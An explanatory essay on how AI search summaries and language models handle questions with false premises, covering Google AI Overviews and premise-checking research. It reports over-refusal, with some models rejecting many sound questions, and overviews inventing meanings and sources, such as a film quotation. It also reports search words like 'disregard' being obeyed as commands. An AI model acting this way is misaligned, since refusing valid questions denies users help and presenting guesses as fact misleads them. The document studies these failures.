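In April 2025 people found that they could type an invented saying into Google, add the word "meaning", and get an explanation. According to the AI Overview, "You can't lick a badger twice" means that you can't trick someone a second time. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports that, for "You can't golf without a fish", the overview suggested that a golf ball might count as a fish because of its shape.

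Adding "meaning" to a search for a phrase presupposes that people use the phrase. It also indicates that the user wants a definition, much as "when" indicates that the user wants a date, and the summary gave one. Engadget attributed the error to the assumption that the phrase was established.

Android Authority's *Here's what's going on with Google's funny explanations of made-up expressions* (2025) reports Google's reply that, for nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the little content available. Google said an overview should appear only when the system is confident it will be helpful and high quality, and that it kept adjusting that cutoff. Android Authority pointed out that the cutoff is hard to set because new expressions appear all the time and people misremember old ones. A system that rejected every unfamiliar phrase would fail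 many people with reasonable questions.

Orland (2025), in *Google search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained* (Ars Technica), partly defended the overviews. He argued that if a child kept asking what the badger phrase meant, an adult would say it was unfamiliar and then try to interpret it. He thought Google's interpretations were often good. "Lick" can mean "defeat", and badger baiting, which the overview mentioned as a likely origin, was a real sport. But he objected that the overviews presented a guess as the accepted meaning of a common saying.

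He found one exception, for "when you see a tortoise, spin in a circle", where the overview noted that the phrase had no widely recognised meaning before suggesting what it might mean. This reply corrects the premise, still helps the user, and would be hard to improve. It also suggests that the system could produce such replies in 2025 but rarely did.

Orland's defence doesn't cover invented sources. One overview attributed "a dog never dances before sunset" to the film *Before Sunrise*, but the line isn't in it. This is a factual error rather than a loose interpretation, and anyone with the script can check it. Checkers can also mistake a real source for an invented one. Orland's list of inventions at first included a Greek myth in which Zeus turns into a golden shower, until readers told him that the myth is real.

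Google's 2024 explanation fits the badger answer less well than the rocks answer, because there was no satirical page about the badger phrase to copy. Web pages could support the part about badger baiting, but the claim that the phrase was a saying came from the query.

### Search terms taken as instructions

On 22 May 2026 people noticed that a Google search for "disregard" no longer showed a definition first. The AI Overview read "Understood. Message disregarded", according to MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google [Updated]* (2026), and a lot of white space pushed the dictionary entry down the page. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reported the same problem with "ignore" and "remember". Google said the overviews were misinterpreting some "action-related queries" and promised a fix. By that afternoon it had stopped showing an overview for "disregard"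 but still showed them for "ignore" and "skip", according to *Google ai overviews search disregard* (2026).

The likely cause is that the language model received the search term as a message addressed to it. People who type one word into a search box nearly always want to look it up, but the word alone doesn't convey that. Matching the keyword against a dictionary would have worked better.

In June, a search for "you mean a lot to me" returned "the feeling is mutual". In *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, Mehta (2026) reported getting similar replies to other affectionate phrases, mixed with ordinary explanations, and wrote that the fix had not yet arrived.

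In October, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* that he had typed a string of nonsense and been told it might be "a typo or random keyboard input". He didn't think the behaviour was new. The reply is sensible and looks like progress, but random letters are the easiest kind of nonsense to spot because they don't form words, whereas the Snoopy question contains only real words. The same sort of detection had misfired in May, when the overview for "skip" called the search "just a test or a typo".

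Schwartz also found that Google shows overviews when no web page matches the query. In those cases, top web results can't support the overview's content.

### Conspiracy queries

People who search for a conspiracy theory may believe the false claim in their query. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) collected results for such queries on two subjects during a week in January 2026. The first was "chemtrails", the old claim that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to change the weather. The second was "15-minute cities", a planning idea to put shops and services within a short trip from home, which some people believe is a plot to control them.

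Searches that used the vocabulary of people who believe a conspiracy theory, such as "15 minute city segregation", produced noticeably different summaries from neutral searches, most of all for lesser-known claims. The summaries generally rejected the theories, though often with little more than the label "misinformation". But 12.5 percent of the summaries about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

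The difference between the subjects is consistent with a data void. The chemtrail theory has been around since the 1990s, and Google demoted bad results about it after criticism in 2015. People have had less time to rebut the newer theory.

How serious the 12.5 percent is depends on what one counts as a failure. In the example Kasianenko and colleagues quote, the query was "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", and the overview said that critics focus on control and that the line between convenience and surveillance can blur. Some people would call that a fair description of a real worry about sensors in cities. But the overview repeats the word "control" from the query without addressing whether 15-minute cities involve any.

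A Google spokesperson replied that AI Overviews, like traditional search, "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query", and that the vast majority are accurate. Matching content to the words in a query is close to the problem itself, which featured snippets also had with the query "presidents in the klan".

### Why the accuracy figures miss this failure

The startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions from OpenAI. The Indian Express reported that the overviews were right 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. More than half of the correct answers linked to pages that didn't fully support them. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors, and Oumi used AI to mark the answers, which can also introduce mistakes.

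The main limitation of SimpleQA here is that it doesn't test whether a system notices false premises. Each question has one short correct answer, so a system that accepted every false premise could still score 100 percent. Suppose a system answers 91 percent of sound questions correctly and fails on every false-premise question. If 13 percent of its users' questions had a false premise, the share that Wang and colleagues found in chatbot conversations, the system would give a good reply to only 79 percent of all questions. The share for Google searches may well be lower, but whatever it is, the system's SimpleQA score would still be 91 percent.

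Xu and colleagues split the overviews from ordinary searches into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the pages that the overview cited. The pages contradicted 4.1 percent of the claims and didn't address another 7.0 percent, at least in the text that the researchers could retrieve. This method is good for finding an invented film quotation, but it would accept "1865" in an overview about Snoopy and could accept a claim copied faithfully from a satirical page about eating rocks.

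Google's own figure from 2024 is even less relevant because it counts only policy violations, which Google found on fewer than one in 7 million of the different queries that produced an overview. Those policies cover harmful and obscene material, not errors such as a wrong explanation of a badger proverb.

Minimal pairs would be a more direct test. Researchers could take real searches with a sound premise, write a false version of each, and count how often the overview for each version contains an objection to the premise.

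## Checking the question before answering it

In January 2021 Google answered the question "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" with "Thomas Edison", who wasn't a linguist. To prevent such answers, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues proposed a premise check, which tests what a question takes for granted (*Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, 2021). Kaplan's CO-OP had checked premises against a closed database in the 1970s. Kim and colleagues tried checking them against Wikipedia articles, where facts are written as sentences.

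### Extract, test, explain

For the question about the lightbulb, the method works like this:

1. **Extract the presuppositions.** A program looks for words and constructions that signal one. "Which linguist" produces "some linguist invented the lightbulb". Other signals include possessives ("Fred's sister" presupposes that Fred has a sister) and verbs such as "discover".
2. **Test each one against evidence.** A language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another compares the presupposition with every sentence of a Wikipedia article. A single supporting sentence is enough to pass. No sentence supports the claim about a linguist, so it fails.
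3. **Explain the failure.** A template turns the failed presupposition into a reply, which gives as the reason that "we could not verify that" some linguist invented the lightbulb.

The template avoids calling the presupposition false because the program has read only one article, and the support might be somewhere else.

The rules in step 1 worked fairly well. Of 162 presuppositions they produced, 134 were valid. Some errors came from applying a rule without regard to meaning. For example, one rule turned "bachelor's degree" into the claim that a bachelor has a degree.

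Step 2 was the weakest, even though Kim and colleagues had repaired the presuppositions by hand before testing it. The best version judged 79 percent of them correctly, while a program that always gave the more common verdict would have got 78 percent. The model's lead was larger on a score that gives both verdicts equal weight, where it reached 0.60 against 0.44 for the program.

Checking a question's premise is hard because people rarely write down what isn't true. An article about the lightbulb has no reason to say that no linguist invented it, so the system has to treat the lack of a supporting sentence as evidence that the premise is false. But the article may also leave out premises that are true.

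Kim and colleagues also tested whether people would want such explanations. Five raters compared replies to 100 questions with failed presuppositions. They preferred a reply that named the presupposition to a bare "This question is unanswerable" and to a reply that gave a random sentence from a related article as the reason, so they weren't simply choosing longer replies. But the researchers had written the good explanations by hand, knowing which presupposition had failed. The study therefore supports only correct explanations, and a system with a weak second step would often give wrong ones.

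### Turning the question into a logical form

Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, tried to make the comparison easier by rewriting the question first. A logical form states a relation and the things it connects, in a fixed order. "When did Oswald kill Lincoln?" would contain the claim *killed(Oswald, Lincoln)*. The order matters, so *killed(Lincoln, Oswald)* is a different claim. The method has four steps:

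1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes the logical form.
2. A retriever looks for the closest match in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts in much the same form. Here it might return *killed(Booth, Lincoln)*.
3. GPT-4o-mini compares the two and decides whether they conflict.
4. If they do, the system adds a note to the question saying that it contains a false premise, and passes it to the model that will answer.

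The table gives the results for a retriever that compares embeddings. "Caught" is the share of false claims that the system flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of true claims that it flagged.

| Test | Original wording: caught | Original wording: false alarms | Logical form: caught | Logical form: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-FPQ (questions about films and other art) | 33% | 20% | 60% | 13% |
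| CREAK (common-sense claims) | 62% | 13% | 88% | 7% |
| FEVER (claims based on Wikipedia) | 96% | 39% | 94% | 16% |

On KG-FPQ, using the logical form only for retrieval raised the share of false-premise questions caught from 33 to 38 percent. The rest of the gain came when GPT-4o-mini also used the logical form for the comparison in step 3. So finding better facts seems to have helped less than stating the claim in a form that makes a mismatch obvious.

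G-retriever, which returns a connected group of facts instead of a single fact, detected 89 percent of the false-premise questions in KG-FPQ using their original wording and 94 percent using their logical forms.

#### How a high accuracy can hide missed premises

Another retriever in the same test caught only 9 percent of the false premises, yet Qin and colleagues report an accuracy of 81 percent for it. Accuracy counts correct verdicts on all questions, so it depends on the mix:

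$$\text{accuracy}=\pi d+(1-\pi)(1-a)$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of questions with a false premise, $d$ is the share of those that the check catches, and $a$ is the false-alarm rate. For this retriever, $d$ was 0.089 and $a$ was 0.067. If one question in seven has a false premise, its accuracy is 81 percent, nearly all of it from not flagging sound questions. If six in seven do, its accuracy falls to 21 percent.

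The published figures imply different mixes of false and sound questions in the test. The accuracy of 81 percent fits one false question in seven, but the F1 scores in the same table fit about 90 false questions and 15 sound ones. The detection rates are safer to use because they don't depend on the mix. The false-alarm rates don't either, but if the test had only 15 sound questions, the drop from 20 to 13 percent would be a difference of one question.

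#### Yes-or-no questions

KG-FPQ also tests something slightly easier than spotting a false presupposition. One of its questions asks whether Hercules is in the cast of the film *The Return of the King*, and a system can correctly answer "no" because the question only asks whether the claim is true. "When did Oswald kill Lincoln?" asks for a date and assumes the false claim that Oswald killed Lincoln.

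Some relations are also harder to check than others. Finding *killed(Booth, Lincoln)* is good evidence against Oswald, since an assassination usually has one killer. But a film has many actors, so finding Elijah Wood in a film's cast is no evidence against Hercules. For relations like this, the check needs a complete list, which brings back the closed-world assumption.

The note in step 4 raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the final answers from 83.8 to 92.4 percent. A general warning that the question might contain a false premise raised it by the same amount. With Qwen 2.5, the general warning lowered accuracy from 92.4 to 86.7 percent, while the specific note raised it to 95.2 percent. According to Qin and colleagues, the general warning makes models too cautious about sound questions.

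### Retrieved documents and reasoning

A knowledge graph covers only some subjects, so most systems retrieve ordinary documents. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) measured whether documents help language models notice false premises. They built 1,000 questions from Wikipedia sentences and the sources those sentences cite. For about 200 of the questions, software changed a detail such as a surname or a date to make the premise false. The researchers told the models they could reply "False premise question". Each model answered the questions once from memory and once with five retrieved documents.

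| Model | Reasoning model? | False premises recognized from memory | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 24% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 8% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 39.5% | 22.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No | 31% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 12.2% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 10% | 1.5% |

On questions with a false premise, documents helped GPT-5 a great deal but made GPT-4.1 mini worse. On simple questions with a sound premise, the same documents raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 11 to 81 percent. GPT-4.1 mini's score probably changed in both cases because the documents contain the original fact, which matches everything in the false-premise question except the altered detail. A model that copies its answer from the best match will do well on sound questions but accept nearly every false premise, as the extractive readers did.

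DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout have the best scores from memory, but Do and colleagues found that both tended to call any question false, which catches false premises but also rejects valid questions.

Do and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are generally more reliable, and three of the four in the table did improve with documents. However, GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 mini in much more than reasoning. Giving the same model more room to reason is a cleaner test. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy at refusing flawed questions rose by less than one percentage point. The newer models' advantage may therefore come partly from other changes in their training.

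RefusalBench gives a model a passage and a question and asks it either to answer or to choose a code for what is wrong. Some questions have a false premise, such as one about a company's "Mars division" when the company has none. On the single-passage version, averaged over all the models, the models answered 4 percent of these questions, chose the false-premise code for 53 percent, and chose the missing-information code for 40 percent.

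That confusion can mislead the user, because "The document doesn't give the Mars division's revenue" suggests that the division exists and that another document might have the figure. Kaplan found the same fault in the answer "Nil".

The instructions probably explain part of the low rate of direct answers, since listing codes for bad questions strongly suggests that some will be bad. Some models refused too often. GPT-4o missed only 4.3 percent of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60 percent of those it could have answered. Across models, Muhamed and colleagues found that the fewer bad questions a model missed, the more good ones it tended to refuse (a correlation of −0.78).

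### Confidence as a warning sign

A check based on the model's confidence in its own answer would take less compute. If a false premise lowered that confidence, the system could challenge the question whenever confidence was low.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on 500 sound and 500 false-premise questions from *CREPE*, the collection of Reddit questions. The measure was the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen false-premise question looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The ranges cover five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters:

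| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| The words of the question, without any language model | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal numbers | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average internal numbers | 0.74–0.78 |

Confidence was close to useless, perhaps because an answer like "1865" fits Lincoln's death whichever killer the question names.

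The best signal is also simple. Researchers run the model on many questions of both kinds and record its internal numbers at the end of each question. They average the numbers for the false-premise questions ($\mu_F$) and for the sound ones ($\mu_S$), and score a new question with numbers $h$ by how far it lies in the direction from one average to the other:

$$s=h\cdot(\mu_F-\mu_S)$$

On an older set of unanswerable questions, a classifier trained on the models' internal numbers scored between 0.97 and 0.99. But a classifier using only the words of the questions scored 0.87, because the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources and used different vocabulary. *CREPE*'s questions all come from one forum, so its lower scores are a better guide to what the models detect about premises.

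Wagner then tested whether the signal could improve a model's replies, giving Llama 3.1 8B 120 questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly contested none of the false premises. With an instruction to point out false assumptions, it contested 74 percent of them but also 57 percent of the sound premises. One reply stated that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen 2.5 7B contested 76 percent of the false premises and 78 percent of the sound ones, so the instruction had made it contest more premises without making it any more accurate.

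Adding the instruction only when the internal signal looked suspicious worked better. Llama then contested 42 percent of the false premises and 14 percent of the sound ones, compared with 26 and 20 percent when the instruction was added to the same number of questions at random. Wagner says the signal roughly tripled the precision of the challenges. Precision usually means the share of challenges that are justified, and by that definition it rose from 56 to 75 percent on this evenly mixed set, a smaller but still useful gain.

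A reply can also contest the right premise without correcting it. When Llama always had the instruction, an automatic check found a valid correction in 47 percent of its replies to the false-premise questions, although the check may have missed some that used different wording. The method also needs access to a model's internal numbers, which outside users of a commercial model don't have.

### The cost of false alarms

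Wang and colleagues compared several ways of checking a question's premise in August 2026, and found that methods that did better on false-premise questions nearly always did worse on ordinary ones. When they weighted the results by their estimate that 13 percent of questions have a false premise, answering without checking the premise did better than every method of checking it.

They traced the problem to checking whether presuppositions are true, which had also been the weakest step in 2021. To isolate this step, they gave models the correct list of presuppositions and asked only whether each was true. The models tended to reject whatever they couldn't confirm. Gemini 3 Flash, with web search, rejected 96 percent of the false presuppositions about cancer but accepted only 31 percent of the true ones. With reasoning also on, it accepted 21 percent of the true ones. It did better on simple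 facts about people and places, rejecting 94 percent of the false presuppositions and accepting 76 percent of the true ones.

The weighting magnifies the effect of such errors. With false-premise questions weighted at 13 percent, each point lost on sound questions cancels 6.7 points gained on false-premise ones. Wang and colleagues' scales run from 1 to 5, so even a method that raised the false-premise score from 1 to 5 would lower the overall score if it lost more than 0.6 points on sound questions.

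Suppose, for illustration, that users ask 1,000 questions, 3 percent of which have a false premise, and that a check catches 90 percent of the false premises but wrongly challenges 10 percent of the sound questions. The check will catch 27 of the 30 false-premise questions and wrongly challenge 97 of the 970 sound ones, so only about 22 percent of its 124 challenges will be justified.

The other two rows apply the rates that Wagner measured for Llama to the same 1,000 questions:

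| Check | Caught | False-alarm rate | False premises caught (of 30) | Sound questions challenged (of 970) | Challenges that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 90% | 10% | 27 | 97 | 22% |
| Llama, always told to look for false assumptions | 74% | 57% | 22 | 553 | 4% |
| Llama, told only when the internal signal is suspicious | 42% | 14% | 13 | 136 | 8% |

The illustrative check produces more false alarms than correct catches. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 2.8 percent for the two to be equal. False alarms could also outnumber catches with Google's snippet detector.

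By overall accuracy, a system with no check would win. It handles 970 of the 1,000 questions correctly, while the illustrative check gives the right verdict on 900. But accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. If catching a false premise does the user an amount of good $B$, and a false alarm does an amount of harm $C$, the check is worth having when

$$27B>97C$$

which means that $B$ must be more than about 3.6 times $C$. For a question about a cancer treatment, it could easily be. For trivia it may not be, unless the system can make its false alarms less harmful.

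The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does when it flags a premise. Google's false-premise detector removes the snippet, so the user loses the whole answer. A false alarm does much less harm if the system gives the answer and adds a note that the premise may be false.

### What a good correction contains

Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *XYBench*, studied replies to people who have misunderstood their own problem. One typical question is how to parse XML with regex. XML is a format for structured data, and regexes are patterns for searching text, which easily break on data with several levels. The person really wants to extract the data, and a program called an XML parser does that better. A cooperative reply, on their account, has three parts:

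- It addresses the stated request, by giving a working pattern or saying that none will do.
- It identifies the misconception, in this case that a regex is a reliable tool for the job.
- It offers something that serves the real goal, here the parser.

These are mostly mistakes about methods, and the question about XML has a direct answer, though not a very useful one. The three parts still apply to false presuppositions. Kim and colleagues reported that in 2021 Bing answered "When did Marie Curie discover Uranium?" with "1896", the year Henri Becquerel discovered that uranium is radioactive. A better answer would be that Curie didn't discover uranium, that Martin Klaproth discovered it in 1789, and that she and her husband discovered polonium and radium in 1898.

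Yerukola and colleagues tested five language models on questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The best model identified the misconception in 60 percent of the questions, while the forum's top-rated answers did so in 79 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the human answers, because the researchers picked discussions in which someone had already mentioned this kind of misunderstanding, and took the reference solutions from the human answers.

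Only 18 percent of those top-rated answers contained all three parts with enough emphasis on the real goal, compared with 20 to 28 percent of the models' replies. Experts often skipped the stated request and went straight to the better method. A request with a false presupposition has no answer, so there is less to skip, and the parts that matter are the correction and the information the person probably wanted.

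The models recognized a better reply more reliably than they produced one. When they had to choose between a reply to the literal request and one that explained the misconception and served the person's real goal, they chose the second 56 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the model and the source of the questions. Telling the models what the person really wanted made their own replies focus on it more, but most still fell short of the human answers.

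A system has good reason to answer the question the user probably meant as well as correct the false premise. Someone who asks when Edison invented the telephone and is told only that he didn't has to ask again. Including the answer also limits the harm when the system wrongly flags a true premise. "John Wilkes Booth shot Lincoln in 1865" corrects a question that names Snoopy as the killer, and it also answers one that names Booth. A system that always replied in full sentences, and took the killer's name from its evidence instead of the question, would give the right facts in both cases even if its premise check failed.

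The full sentence isn't quite enough, because a reader looking for a date may miss the changed name, just as people overlook Moses. When the system has good evidence against the premise, it should report that directly. When it has only failed to find support, it should report that instead, as in Kim and colleagues' template.

Guessing the intended question can also go wrong. Someone who asks when Oswald killed Lincoln may have confused the killers or the presidents. The system can cover both possibilities by answering that Booth shot Lincoln in 1865 and Oswald shot Kennedy in 1963. If the person could have meant many things, it's better to correct the mistake and ask what they meant.

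Checking the premise before answering matters most when acting on a false one could hurt someone. Qin and colleagues give the example "Is penicillin safe for treating my shellfish allergy symptoms?", to which a language model replied that penicillin is generally safe for most people. That is true, but penicillin treats bacterial infections and does nothing for an allergy. A good reply would begin with that fact, then say that antihistamines can relieve mild symptoms and that anyone with swelling in the throat or trouble breathing needs emergency help.
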